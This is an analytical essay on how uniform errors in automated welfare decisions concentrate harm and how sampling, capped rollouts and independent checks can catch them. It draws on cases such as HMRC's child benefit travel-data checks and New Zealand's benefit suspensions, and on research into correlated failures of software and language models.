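The argument about fixed jobs applies only when the number of places is limited. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms would leave fewer people without work. They set this case aside because it assumes that separate algorithms create extra jobs. They also accept that a shared ranking could exclude more people from film awards, since one actor can win them all. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

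They do not discuss benefits or debts, so applying their argument to either is an inference. A benefit works like the threshold case, because everyone who meets the criteria should be paid. When a program wrongly refuses someone, no other claimant receives her money. Likewise, Robodebt's false debts did not spare anyone else a debt. A flawed rule can therefore increase the number of people wronged, up to everyone it covers, so the reassurance that the same number would lose anyway does not apply.

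Some public decisions fill a fixed number of places, so errors change who is selected but not how many people are. If a council has 90 flats to let, a bad rule gives them to the wrong people but still houses 90 households. If DWP staff can carry out only a certain number of Targeted Case Reviews, a bad selection model changes who has to go through one, but not the total. Before a decision is automated, an official can check whether it is of this kind by asking whether wrongly refusing one person gives the place to someone else.

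When decisions don't fill a fixed number of places, the total number of errors can vary. In the earlier example of a rule of unknown quality, there were about 1,000 errors if the rule was sound and about 11,000 if it was flawed. Whether that uncertainty is itself harmful depends on whether 11,000 errors are more than 11 times as bad as 1,000.

### When concentration adds harm

Errors can be concentrated on the same people or in the same period. In the earlier example of monthly payments, the office and the program made the same number of wrong payments in a year, but the office's were spread over about 21,500 people and the program's went to only 2,000.

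Suppose each wrong payment is too low and a landlord evicts any tenant who is short three times in a year. About 150 of the 100,000 claimants would be evicted if the errors were independent, compared with all 2,000 of those the program underpays. But if the main burden is the effort of appealing, the program does less harm, because 2,000 people can each challenge all their payments at once, while 21,500 people would have to appeal the office's errors.

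The program also distributes risk less fairly. The office exposes every eligible claimant to a 2 per cent risk of incorrect payment each month, whereas under the program most face no risk and 2,000 are certain to be paid incorrectly. Hedden and Raghavan reject the idea that job candidates should all have some chance of success, partly because some candidates deserve the job more than others, but that reason doesn't apply to eligible claimants, who all have the same right to correct payment.

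A queue shows the effect of errors that arrive together. Return to the rule of unknown quality, and suppose all the letters go out in one week, everyone with a wrong decision appeals immediately, and the appeals desk settles 50 cases a week. With n appeals, the last person waits n/50 weeks and the average person waits half as long, so:

total waiting = n × n/100 = n²/100 person-weeks

| | Errors | Total waiting (person-weeks) |
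| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of 100 separate caseworkers | about 2,000 | about 41,000 |
| Program with a sound rule (90% chance) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Program with a flawed rule (10% chance) | 11,000 | 1,210,000 |
| Program, average over both possibilities | 2,000 | 130,000 |

The program has the same expected number of errors as the office but causes about three times as much expected waiting. Because total waiting grows with the square of the number of errors, 11 times as many errors cause 121 times as much waiting. If the rule is flawed, the last person waits 220 weeks, more than four years.

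That calculation treats every appeal as a separate dispute, but uniform errors don't have to be handled that way. About 10,000 of the 11,000 errors come from the same flaw, so the agency could set those cases aside, settle the question once and correct them together. If it did so 20 weeks after sending the letters, the program's expected waiting would fall to about 30,000 person-weeks, less than the office's. The two would be equal if the correction took about 31 weeks. Correction can take much longer than that, as it did with Robodebt, whose averaging continued for more than three years after the full rollout.

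The program can do better than the office here only because 2,000 simultaneous appeals already overload the desk. If the letters went out evenly over a year, the office would produce about 38 appeals a week, which the desk could handle, while a flawed rule would produce about 212. The office would then do better unless the agency caught the flaw almost immediately. Joint correction helps most where appeals are already badly backed up, as they were in the American disability system.

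Joint correction also requires records. An agency that has kept its data can run the corrected program on every past case and list those whose result changes, much as pymetrics re-ran its models for the researchers. DWP, by contrast, expected to take about two years to find the carers its staff had treated wrongly. But re-running a program cannot supply facts that nobody collected. It could have identified everyone with an averaged Robodebt debt, but it could not have shown what each person had earned in each fortnight.

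People harmed by the same flaw also share a legal question, which made the Robodebt class action possible. When the harm comes from a hundred unrelated mistakes, the victims have little basis for a joint case, and many of them would never find a lawyer for a dispute over £300.

Defenders of uniform rules often add that such rules treat like cases alike. This is a real advantage over deciders as inconsistent as the Miami immigration judges, but it matters little when the rule is wrong. Creel and Hellman point out that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A program that counts every repaid loan as income treats claimants with repaid loans consistently, but it treats them differently from equally poor claimants without such loans.

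Some damage cannot be corrected. A refund in week 20 does not return a flat lost in week five, and later compensation could not give Felicity de Somerville's daughter the medical care she missed at the time. Scattered errors can cause such damage too, but usually to fewer people at a time. When a wrong decision could make someone lose their home or harm their health, fast repair is not enough to make uniform error acceptable. The agency also has to limit how many people a new rule can affect before someone has checked its results.

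## Finding a flawed rule and stopping it

An auditor checking the program that counts repaid loans as income might compare 100 of its decisions with the program's specification. All 100 would pass, because wherever a claimant has a repaid loan, the program has subtracted the money as the specification requires. Compliance checks like this miss uniform errors, in which the program follows a flawed rule every time. They work well on scattered error, because a caseworker who misreads a payslip has departed from the instructions and the file shows it.

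The same flaw is easy to find if an auditor asks what each claimant should have received. From one bad file she can tell what happened in every similar case, so she only needs a sample large enough to contain one. If a flaw affects a share s of cases, a random sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when n is 3/s. She therefore needs about 30 files to find a flaw that affects one case in ten, and about 600 to find the repaid-loan flaw, which affects one in 200. Each file takes longer to check, though, because she needs facts from outside the program, for instance from a call to the claimant.

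### Child benefit and the flight records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but once HMRC accepts a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. Some families move abroad and keep receiving the money. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office, the interior ministry, match claimants against airline passenger records and return the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

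*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first looked up each name in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show whether someone still has a job with a British employer. This check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 people, stopped their payments at once and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It judged 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 per cent in its other child benefit checks.

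The full version began in August 2025 with three changes. HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped, because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time and it considered the check too complicated for their temporary replacements. It also sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions. The third change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office data covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun. Nothing had looked unusual because the share of claimants that the Home Office matched had stayed about the same.

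Suppose a woman flew to Spain in 2021, came home by ferry, and had her first baby in 2024. The pilot would have ignored such an old trip. The full version included the trip but used only flight data, so she appeared never to have returned. HMRC could then stop the benefit for a child who had not been born when she travelled. If she had a job, the PAYE check would probably have cleared her, but only after her payments had stopped.

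Northern Ireland had a similar problem. A family that flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border had a record of leaving but not of returning. The records could also include people who never travelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family that did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Home Office had warned HMRC that Home Office records alone could not establish residence.

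HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and judged the evidence. A person was therefore involved in all 23,794 suspensions, but the staff worked from one list and one set of guidance, without the check most likely to reveal a mistake. They applied a uniform error by hand, as in the first year of Robodebt's averaging.

No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise. At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to drop the early PAYE check and lengthen the form. A cross-government board gave final approval for the data sharing in July, after reviewing the pilot results. HMRC did not tell the board that it was changing the process, and no rule required it to.

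| Week beginning (2025) | Enquiries opened | Opened so far | Calls from claimants | Calls per 100 active enquiries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 August | 312 | 962 | 85 | 10 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,999 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,437 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,957 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 9,564 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 13,588 | 1,486 | 12 |
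| 13 October | 4,599 | 18,187 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 23,427 | 2,798 | 13 |
| 27 October | 743 | 24,170 | 3,205 | 16 |

HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. The next week it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had opened almost 6,000 more, about 370 of them without suspending payments. If the rest were typical, about 3,300 eligible families lost payments after HMRC knew something was wrong. The formula for accumulated harm counts only the weeks before detection, so it would leave these families out.

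The calls were a weak warning. HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, and the rate had already reached 10 per 100 in August, when the numbers were very small. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise. The 23,794 families were about one in 290 of those receiving the benefit, so their complaints were bound to be too few to show in the total.

### What 90 cases could have shown

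In the pilot, 46 per cent of the people HMRC investigated either proved eligible or dropped out at the PAYE check. In the full version, the figure was 59 per cent. A manager could have detected a change of that size from a small sample. Suppose she takes 46 per cent as her benchmark, accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the true share is 59 per cent. The standard formula for a one-sided test gives the number of cases she needs:

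n = [1.645 × √(0.46 × 0.54) + 0.84 × √(0.59 × 0.41)]² / (0.59 − 0.46)² ≈ 90

The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. The manager would raise the alarm if 50 or more of the 90 people were eligible. That would happen about 4 times in 100 if nothing had changed since the pilot, and about 78 times in 100 if the share had risen to 59 per cent.

HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries before it expanded the exercise in mid-September, and about 240 of them had closed. That was more than enough cases to estimate the share of people who were eligible, but the estimate would have been too high because eligible people's cases closed much sooner. By the end of December, HMRC had finished 93 per cent of the cases it eventually found eligible and only 10 per cent of the ineligible ones. More than nine in ten finished cases were therefore eligible at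 that point, compared with a final share of 59 per cent.

The manager can avoid this trap by choosing her 90 cases at random when they open and keeping the unfinished ones in the count. Once 50 of the 90 have proved eligible, she can raise the alarm whatever happens to the other 40. Someone has to speed up the sampled cases, for example by phoning each person, because at HMRC's actual pace only 45 per cent of a typical group of cases would have been confirmed eligible by mid-November, too few to trigger the alarm.

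The National Audit Office cautions that the pilot and the full version are hard to compare. They ran the PAYE check at different points, and the later check was simpler and tended to favour the claimant. From late October, HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, which HMRC thinks explains the difference. Some people who passed in the full version might have failed the pilot's stricter test. A sample drawn and finished in August and September would have avoided the phone confirmations, but someone would still have had to run the pilot's PAYE check on it.

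The share of eligible people among those who lost payments matters more to families. It was 39 per cent in the pilot, because the PAYE check came before the suspensions, and 59 per cent in the full version.

An even quicker test, which needed no replies from claimants, was for an experienced officer to check 100 letters before they went out. The late PAYE check cleared 22 per cent of the cases, so she would have found around 20 letters addressed to people with evidence of a current British job.

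A single sample of 90 would not have exposed the Northern Ireland problem. About 800 of the claimants lived there, so the sample would have contained about three of them. A separate sample of Northern Ireland cases could have been small. If 80 per cent of those cases were eligible, for example, checking 12 would be enough to distinguish that share from 46 per cent about four times in five. But HMRC first had to know which cases were from Northern Ireland. It originally told MPs there were 346, according to The Detail, and later corrected this to about 800.

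Testing a separate sample from each group raises the chance of a false alarm. If a manager tests 20 groups, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, she should expect one alarm even when nothing is wrong. When a single group stands out, she should draw a second sample from it before changing anything.

### Why the counts of wrongly affected families differ

| Published | Figure | What it counts |
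| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | More than 3,600 | Payments HMRC had restored so far |
| January 2026 | About 17,000 | Payments HMRC said it had restored by the end of December |
| March 2026 | About 13,700 | Families HMRC then considered wrongly suspended |
| June 2026 | 14,156 | 8,829 people found eligible plus 5,327 cleared by the PAYE check |
| June 2026 | Over 8,000 | Apparently only the first of those two groups |

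The first figure, from Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, was low because most cases were still open. The last figure and the 59 per cent come from the summary that the National Audit Office published with its report.

The January figure, reported in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, is harder to explain because it is higher than the later totals, and a count of restored payments should only grow as more cases close. In February, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said in a written answer, *Child Benefit* (2026), that HMRC was checking the quality of its data. In another answer, he said that HMRC could not fully separate people the PAYE check had cleared from those who had sent evidence. HMRC told MPs in March that it had underestimated how effective the exercise was.

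The figure of 14,156 may itself be too low. By April, 507 people whom HMRC had first judged ineligible were having their cases reconsidered, and in the pilot about 14 per cent of such findings were overturned on appeal. HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply to its letter, so the 9,010 it counts as ineligible may include eligible families who never received it.

### Fifteen weeks of correct answers in New Zealand

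In New Zealand, the flaw was in the law itself. The Mandatory Reviews Act 2025, which Parliament passed under urgency, requires people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once a year. If they don't reply in time, the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) suspends their payments. Most pensioners also get a Winter Energy Payment, which needs no review because it doesn't depend on their income. MSD meant to leave it out of the new checks, but nobody wrote the exemption into the bill. A pensioner who missed the deadline for confirming his disability allowance therefore lost his energy payment too.

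The payments began on 28 April 2026, and on 30 April a staff member asked why some people's payments had stopped, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Staff, clients and MPs' offices sent more queries over the next three months. MSD kept replying that the system was working as the law intended, an answer its own review later called "technically correct", the Otago Daily Times reported. Senior leaders learned of the problem on 13 August, 15 weeks after the first query. By 15 August, MSD had resumed and backdated the payments, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment*.

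The problem affected 16,270 people, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026). MSD first counted 14,862 because it had missed two groups. The Otago Daily Times figure of 16,720 looks like 16,270 with two digits swapped.

The warnings seemed like individual complaints partly because they went to different offices. If one in 100 of the affected pensioners had complained, and their complaints had been spread evenly over 100 offices, each office would have received fewer than two in 15 weeks. Someone reading all the complaints would have seen about 11 a week, all about the same payment and following the same kind of review.

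The way staff answered the complaints hid the problem further. They checked each suspension against the law and found, correctly, that the law allowed it. Someone who had worked on the bill could have recognised the mistake from a single case, knowing that nobody meant to stop these payments. The review concluded that the first queries should have prompted MSD to ask whether the law matched the policy. Senior officials received warnings about Robodebt and set them aside, but in New Zealand the warnings apparently never reached senior officials, so a better route for complaints might have been enough.

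A second fault affected people who had done everything asked of them. MSD expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80 per cent did, and more of them used paper than it had planned for. Replies piled up unread, and payments stopped when staff did not process the replies in time. The Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up* describes 84-year-old Tom Evison, who handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before the deadline. On 28 July he lost his disability allowance because of the backlog and his energy payment because of the missing exemption. Together these losses cut his fortnightly payments by about NZ$200, roughly the cost of a week's groceries.

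MSD could not say how many people the backlog had affected, because the reasons for suspensions were in individual files. The Otago Daily Times reported that the prime minister had meanwhile told Parliament he was confident that delays had not led to wrongful cancellations of main benefits. Staff went through 51,000 files by hand and found 2,460 people who had lost a main benefit and 11,990 who had lost a supplementary payment, with some overlap.

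### When the database has the last word

Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, R370 (about US$23) a month for people with almost no income, had much less chance to correct a mistake than British and New Zealand claimants, who could send evidence to a person. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated result as definitive. The system checked bank accounts and government databases. Any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for a relative, as with the shop assistant's £300. Some databases were out of date and could show a job the applicant no longer had.

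The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. The number of wrong refusals cannot be worked out from those totals, because some people will have found work or not applied. It cannot be worked out from the system's records either, because a borrowed deposit looks the same in them as a wage. Appeals were also online only. To estimate the error rate, someone would have had to contact a sample of refused applicants and ask what the deposits were.

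In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and in mid-August 2026 the case was still awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal.

### Keeping the first batch small

HMRC restarted its exercise in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week. It ran the PAYE check first and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the supposed absence. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff phoned and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the new forms.

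At 50 cases a week, HMRC would open the 90 cases needed for the sampling test in under two weeks, but the results would take longer. Claimants have a month to answer the first letter. If they don't, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides. A case opened in the first week of March might not have finished until May. HMRC doubled the limit to 100 in the second half of April, before the slowest of the first cases could have closed. This added little risk because it affected only 50 more people a week, but a jump from 50 to several thousand then would have repeated the mistake of the previous September.

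The safest approach is to fix the size of the first batch in advance and open no more cases until all of them have closed, or until the sample has clearly passed or failed. Before sending the first letter, the agency should also write down which groups it will sample and what result will stop the expansion. Otherwise managers can explain away any disappointing figure. The count should start again when anyone changes the rule, the data or the staff. HMRC, for example, ran a good pilot but then stopped using the process it had tested.

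The child benefit figures allow us to estimate the cost of waiting. If HMRC had stopped at 2,000 enquiries, about 13,000 eligible families would have kept their payments, but so would about 8,300 ineligible families. At 2026–27 rates, a family with the average number of children receives about £170 a month, so each month of delay would have cost roughly £1.4 million, some of which HMRC might have recovered later.

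A limit as low as 50 cases a week can only be temporary. At that rate, the 23,794 cases of the first rollout would have taken more than nine years. HMRC had hoped to find about 75,000 ineligible claims in five years. If 38 per cent of enquiries found an ineligible claim, that would take around 760 enquiries a week.

Following a sample of 90 cases from the whole caseload and 12 from each of ten groups, at three hours a case, would take about 630 hours, or four months for one person. HMRC could easily have afforded it. It had expected this exercise and some smaller ones to save £389 million at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1, compared with the 3 to 1 the Treasury usually asks for. On those estimates, it could have spent another £100 million on avoiding mistakes and still met the standard.

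### Warning people before stopping the money

In its first rollout, HMRC suspended child benefit payments before asking recipients any questions. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC argued in an internal document that suspensions protected public funds and prompted people to get in touch. The argument has some force, because people who have moved abroad have little reason to answer a letter they can ignore without consequence. But the second rollout gets the same effect by suspending only people who have not replied within a month.

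Giving everyone in the first rollout a month's warning before suspending payments would have cost about £1.5 million in an extra month of payments to the 9,010 ineligible families. HMRC put the savings from that rollout at £60 million. Without a warning, each month of suspension withheld about £2.4 million from the 14,156 families who were entitled to the money.

A warning is useful only if someone reads the replies. Evison had already answered his letter, but the system still stopped his payments on schedule. An agency can prevent this by blocking any suspension while the person's reply is unread. Some people will send useless paperwork to gain time, and the agency will pay them for longer. It will also have a strong reason to hire enough staff, because the agency, rather than claimants, will lose money during a backlog.

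Agencies should ask for evidence that people have at home. HMRC originally asked for four kinds, including letters from a school and a GP. It now asks for bank statements and proof of the return journey, and a claimant who never travelled can sign a declaration saying so.

### Someone who reads the complaints and someone who can stop

Pooling complaints means recording them in one place, with the payment concerned, the reason it stopped, and what the claimant says is wrong. Someone then has to look for repeats, and should ask the people who designed the rule whether they intended the result and the lawyers whether the rule permits it. MSD's review recommended closer monitoring of complaints and system problems after a change goes live. Recording the details slows down every call, and some clusters of complaints will be about rules that work as intended but that people dislike.

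Most of the child benefit families could see that their money had stopped. But a flaw that pays everyone £5 too little might prompt almost no calls for the agency to pool, so it still needs its random samples.

Whoever finds a flaw has to be able to reach someone with the authority to stop the rule that same day. HMRC had no such person in 2025. It has since set up a working group, led by a director, to decide whether to open more cases. A group can weigh evidence carefully, but it has to meet before it can act, and HMRC opened more than 5,000 enquiries in the week after it realised it had a problem. One named official, with a deputy to cover holidays, could pause new cases and leave the group to decide when to resume. That official should not also be responsible for delivering the savings.

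Sometimes a pause will be a mistake, and the agency will go on paying people it shouldn't. That risk is easier to accept if everyone knows beforehand what a pause involves. For people already receiving a benefit, it can mean getting the old amount while someone investigates. New applicants have no old amount, so pausing a program like South Africa's would leave them with nothing unless officials could decide their claims by hand or pay them provisionally.

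The law can also make a flawed rule hard to stop. New Zealand's statute still required the suspensions when MSD's leaders learned of them, and the minister had to explain that the ministry could legally resume payments because it had carried out a review. Lawyers should work out before launch how an agency could legally stop a flawed rule.

### Correcting everyone at once

Once HMRC understood that the missing PAYE check had caused many of the suspensions, it trained the temporary staff to run a simplified version on every open case. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 families' payments. New Zealand's pensioners did not have to do anything either, and Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, told them so in its *Winter Energy Payment update*.

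This kind of correction pays some people who aren't entitled, because a simple test can't pick out every exception, such as someone who has a British employer but lives in France. The agency has to decide how many of these payments it will accept in return for speed. It also needs to have recorded why each payment stopped. MSD could find the pensioners with the missing exemption within days, but it had to read 51,000 files to find the people caught in the backlog.

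The two agencies dealt with the remaining harm differently. HMRC offered compensation to claimants who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible families it had suspended. HMRC cites the low number of complaints as a sign that claimants did not find the experience so bad. It may also mean that people who had just filled in a 73-question form did not want another dispute with the tax authority. New Zealand law allows only arrears for wrongful suspensions, not compensation. A fixed payment to everyone affected would reach more people, but it would overpay those who barely noticed the suspension and underpay those who fell behind on rent.

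### Whether prevention can work

Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017 and was ignored by the department, doubts that such safeguards are enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) finds that Australia's reforms have restored adequate ways to fix individual grievances but neglected systemic harm. He considers preventive measures problematic for mass decisions in human services. He writes that preventive checks, tribunals and courts in several countries have all failed against automated welfare schemes. The causes he cites include weak scrutiny during development, secrecy after launch, and political pressure to attach tougher conditions to welfare.

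The child benefit case partly supports him. After a successful pilot, an assessment of the effects on different groups, and a review by a cross-government board, HMRC staff changed the process at a workshop. New Zealand's missing exemption went uncorrected through the drafting of the bill and a vote in Parliament.

A limit on new cases and a sample of outcomes are less open to this objection because they don't require anyone to foresee the flaw. They would have worked against the five-year data window, which HMRC didn't know about. But Carney's point about political pressure applies to them as much as to any check before launch. HMRC had assumed its exercise would save £128 million in the first year, and a manager who held it to 50 cases a week would have had to tell the Treasury that it would not save most of that money. Robodebt's savings were in the budget before DHS sent its first letter.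 A finance ministry could remove much of this pressure by not counting any savings from a new rule until the first batch of cases has closed.

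## Testing whether a second system is an independent check

An agency can buy other programs to check its own. Suppose three of them review every decision before it is sent to the claimant, and each misses 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 per cent, of the wrong decisions would get past all three. Out of 100,000 wrong decisions, 12 or 13 would reach a claimant.

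Many more wrong decisions get through if the checks share even a small source of error. Suppose the designers of all three used the same manual, which treats repaid loans as income, and that this explains a tenth of what each check misses. Each check still misses 5 per cent of wrong decisions, 0.5 per cent because of the manual and 4.5 per cent for reasons of its own. But all three miss the same 0.5 per cent, so 500 of the 100,000 wrong decisions get through because of the manual. About nine more get through because of the checks' separate failings, which makes a total of about 509, some 40 times as many as if the checks were independent.

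### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers do the same calculation for backup equipment. They call it the beta-factor model of common-cause failure, which is the failure of several supposedly separate parts for one shared reason. Beta (β) is the share of each part's failures that come from the shared cause. If each of n checks misses a wrong decision with probability q, then approximately:

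chance that all n checks miss = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

| Number of checks, each missing 5% | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.062% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.051% | 0.50% |

When β is 0.1, a fourth check adds almost no protection, because no number of checks can push the total below βq, which is 0.5 per cent. Removing most of the shared cause helps far more. With three checks, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 stops almost nine in ten of the mistakes that would otherwise get through.

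The model is crude. It assumes that the shared cause defeats every check at once, but a bad manual might mislead two designers and not the third. It also needs a value for β. Engineers can estimate this from past breakdowns of similar equipment, but an agency buying new software has no such record. β plays much the same role as the uncertain quality of a shared rule in the earlier calculation, though it concerns several checks of one case rather than one rule applied to many cases.

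### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to get independent checks by having several people write the same program separately. In this method, called N-version programming, all the versions run on each input and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of programs into the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed. Advocates' claims about the method's reliability depended on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

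Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could use any reference book but were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure for each case in which any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the 28th program's.

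Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the cases. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. They subtracted from 1 the probability that no program fails on a given case and the probability that exactly one does. The result was about 126 shared failures in a million cases. The programs produced 1,255, including two cases on which eight of them failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

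Programs written at different universities still failed on many of the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and two Irvine programs also failed on all of them. Another Virginia program failed on 2,297 cases and an Irvine program failed on 936. They had 325 failures in common, when chance alone would have produced about two.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be hard for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. They also suggested that compilers and tests tend to catch the mistakes peculiar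 to one programmer and miss the common ones. If so, thorough testing improves each program but makes the programs' remaining failures more alike.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their figures partly support voting. About 70 per cent of the shared failures involved just two or three of the 27 programs, so a vote among all 27 would have given the right answer in those cases. Here the beta-factor model would be too pessimistic. The experiment also used one fairly small program, written mostly by people with less than a year's work experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed their work.

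### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to write and test software. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests.

More than half of those 48 never failed in a million cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Switching to another language or another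 company's agent did not reliably avoid this mistake. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible trio of the 48 programs. The worst single program failed on more than 10,000 cases and the worst trio on 419. In each of the three languages, 419 is also the number of cases on which at least two programs failed together. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one program but left the shared mistake in place.

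Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems and 12 models to measure how much of its possible benefit voting delivers. When five programs voted, the share of problems they solved completely rose from 88 to 91 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to roughly 95 per cent. Voting therefore gave less than half of the possible gain, and under 30 per cent of it when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. Neither this paper nor the one by Ron and colleagues has been peer reviewed yet, but their results agree with each other and with the peer-reviewed experiment of 1986.

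### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Programming is a narrow test, but the peer-reviewed paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models on questions from many subjects. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often a pair chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

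| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because the Helm questions have three wrong answers each and most of the Hugging Face ones have nine.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes a pair agree more. On Helm, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture (the underlying design of the model) about 8, and higher accuracy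 in both models about 5. An agency that buys the two most accurate models therefore gets fewer errors from each, but should expect more of the remaining errors to coincide.

This matters when one model reviews another. Kim and colleagues had some of the models mark the others' answers. Each marker overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

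The 60 per cent figure has limits as a guide for an agency. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The figure also doesn't measure how often both models get the same question wrong. Many official decisions have only two possible answers, such as eligible or not eligible, so two systems that both get a case wrong must give the same wrong answer. The agency therefore needs to know how many cases both systems get wrong.

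Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the wrong answers chosen by the other 36 to estimate how often the pair would share a wrong answer by chance. The models still shared wrong answers more often than chance predicts, but the excess was modest, about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

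They mainly wanted to predict which pairs fail together without using the test questions. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers of two models into one file. The more patterns two texts share, the smaller that file is. They then adjusted for how often each text used particular characters. The pairs with the least similar texts scored 0.086 for shared errors, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference.

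The correlation between textual difference and shared errors was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and meaning, and it was negative for all ten sets of questions. This relationship is consistent but weak, so the method can help an agency choose which systems to test together, but it can't replace the test. The work has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Forecasts, and whether people pick up the errors

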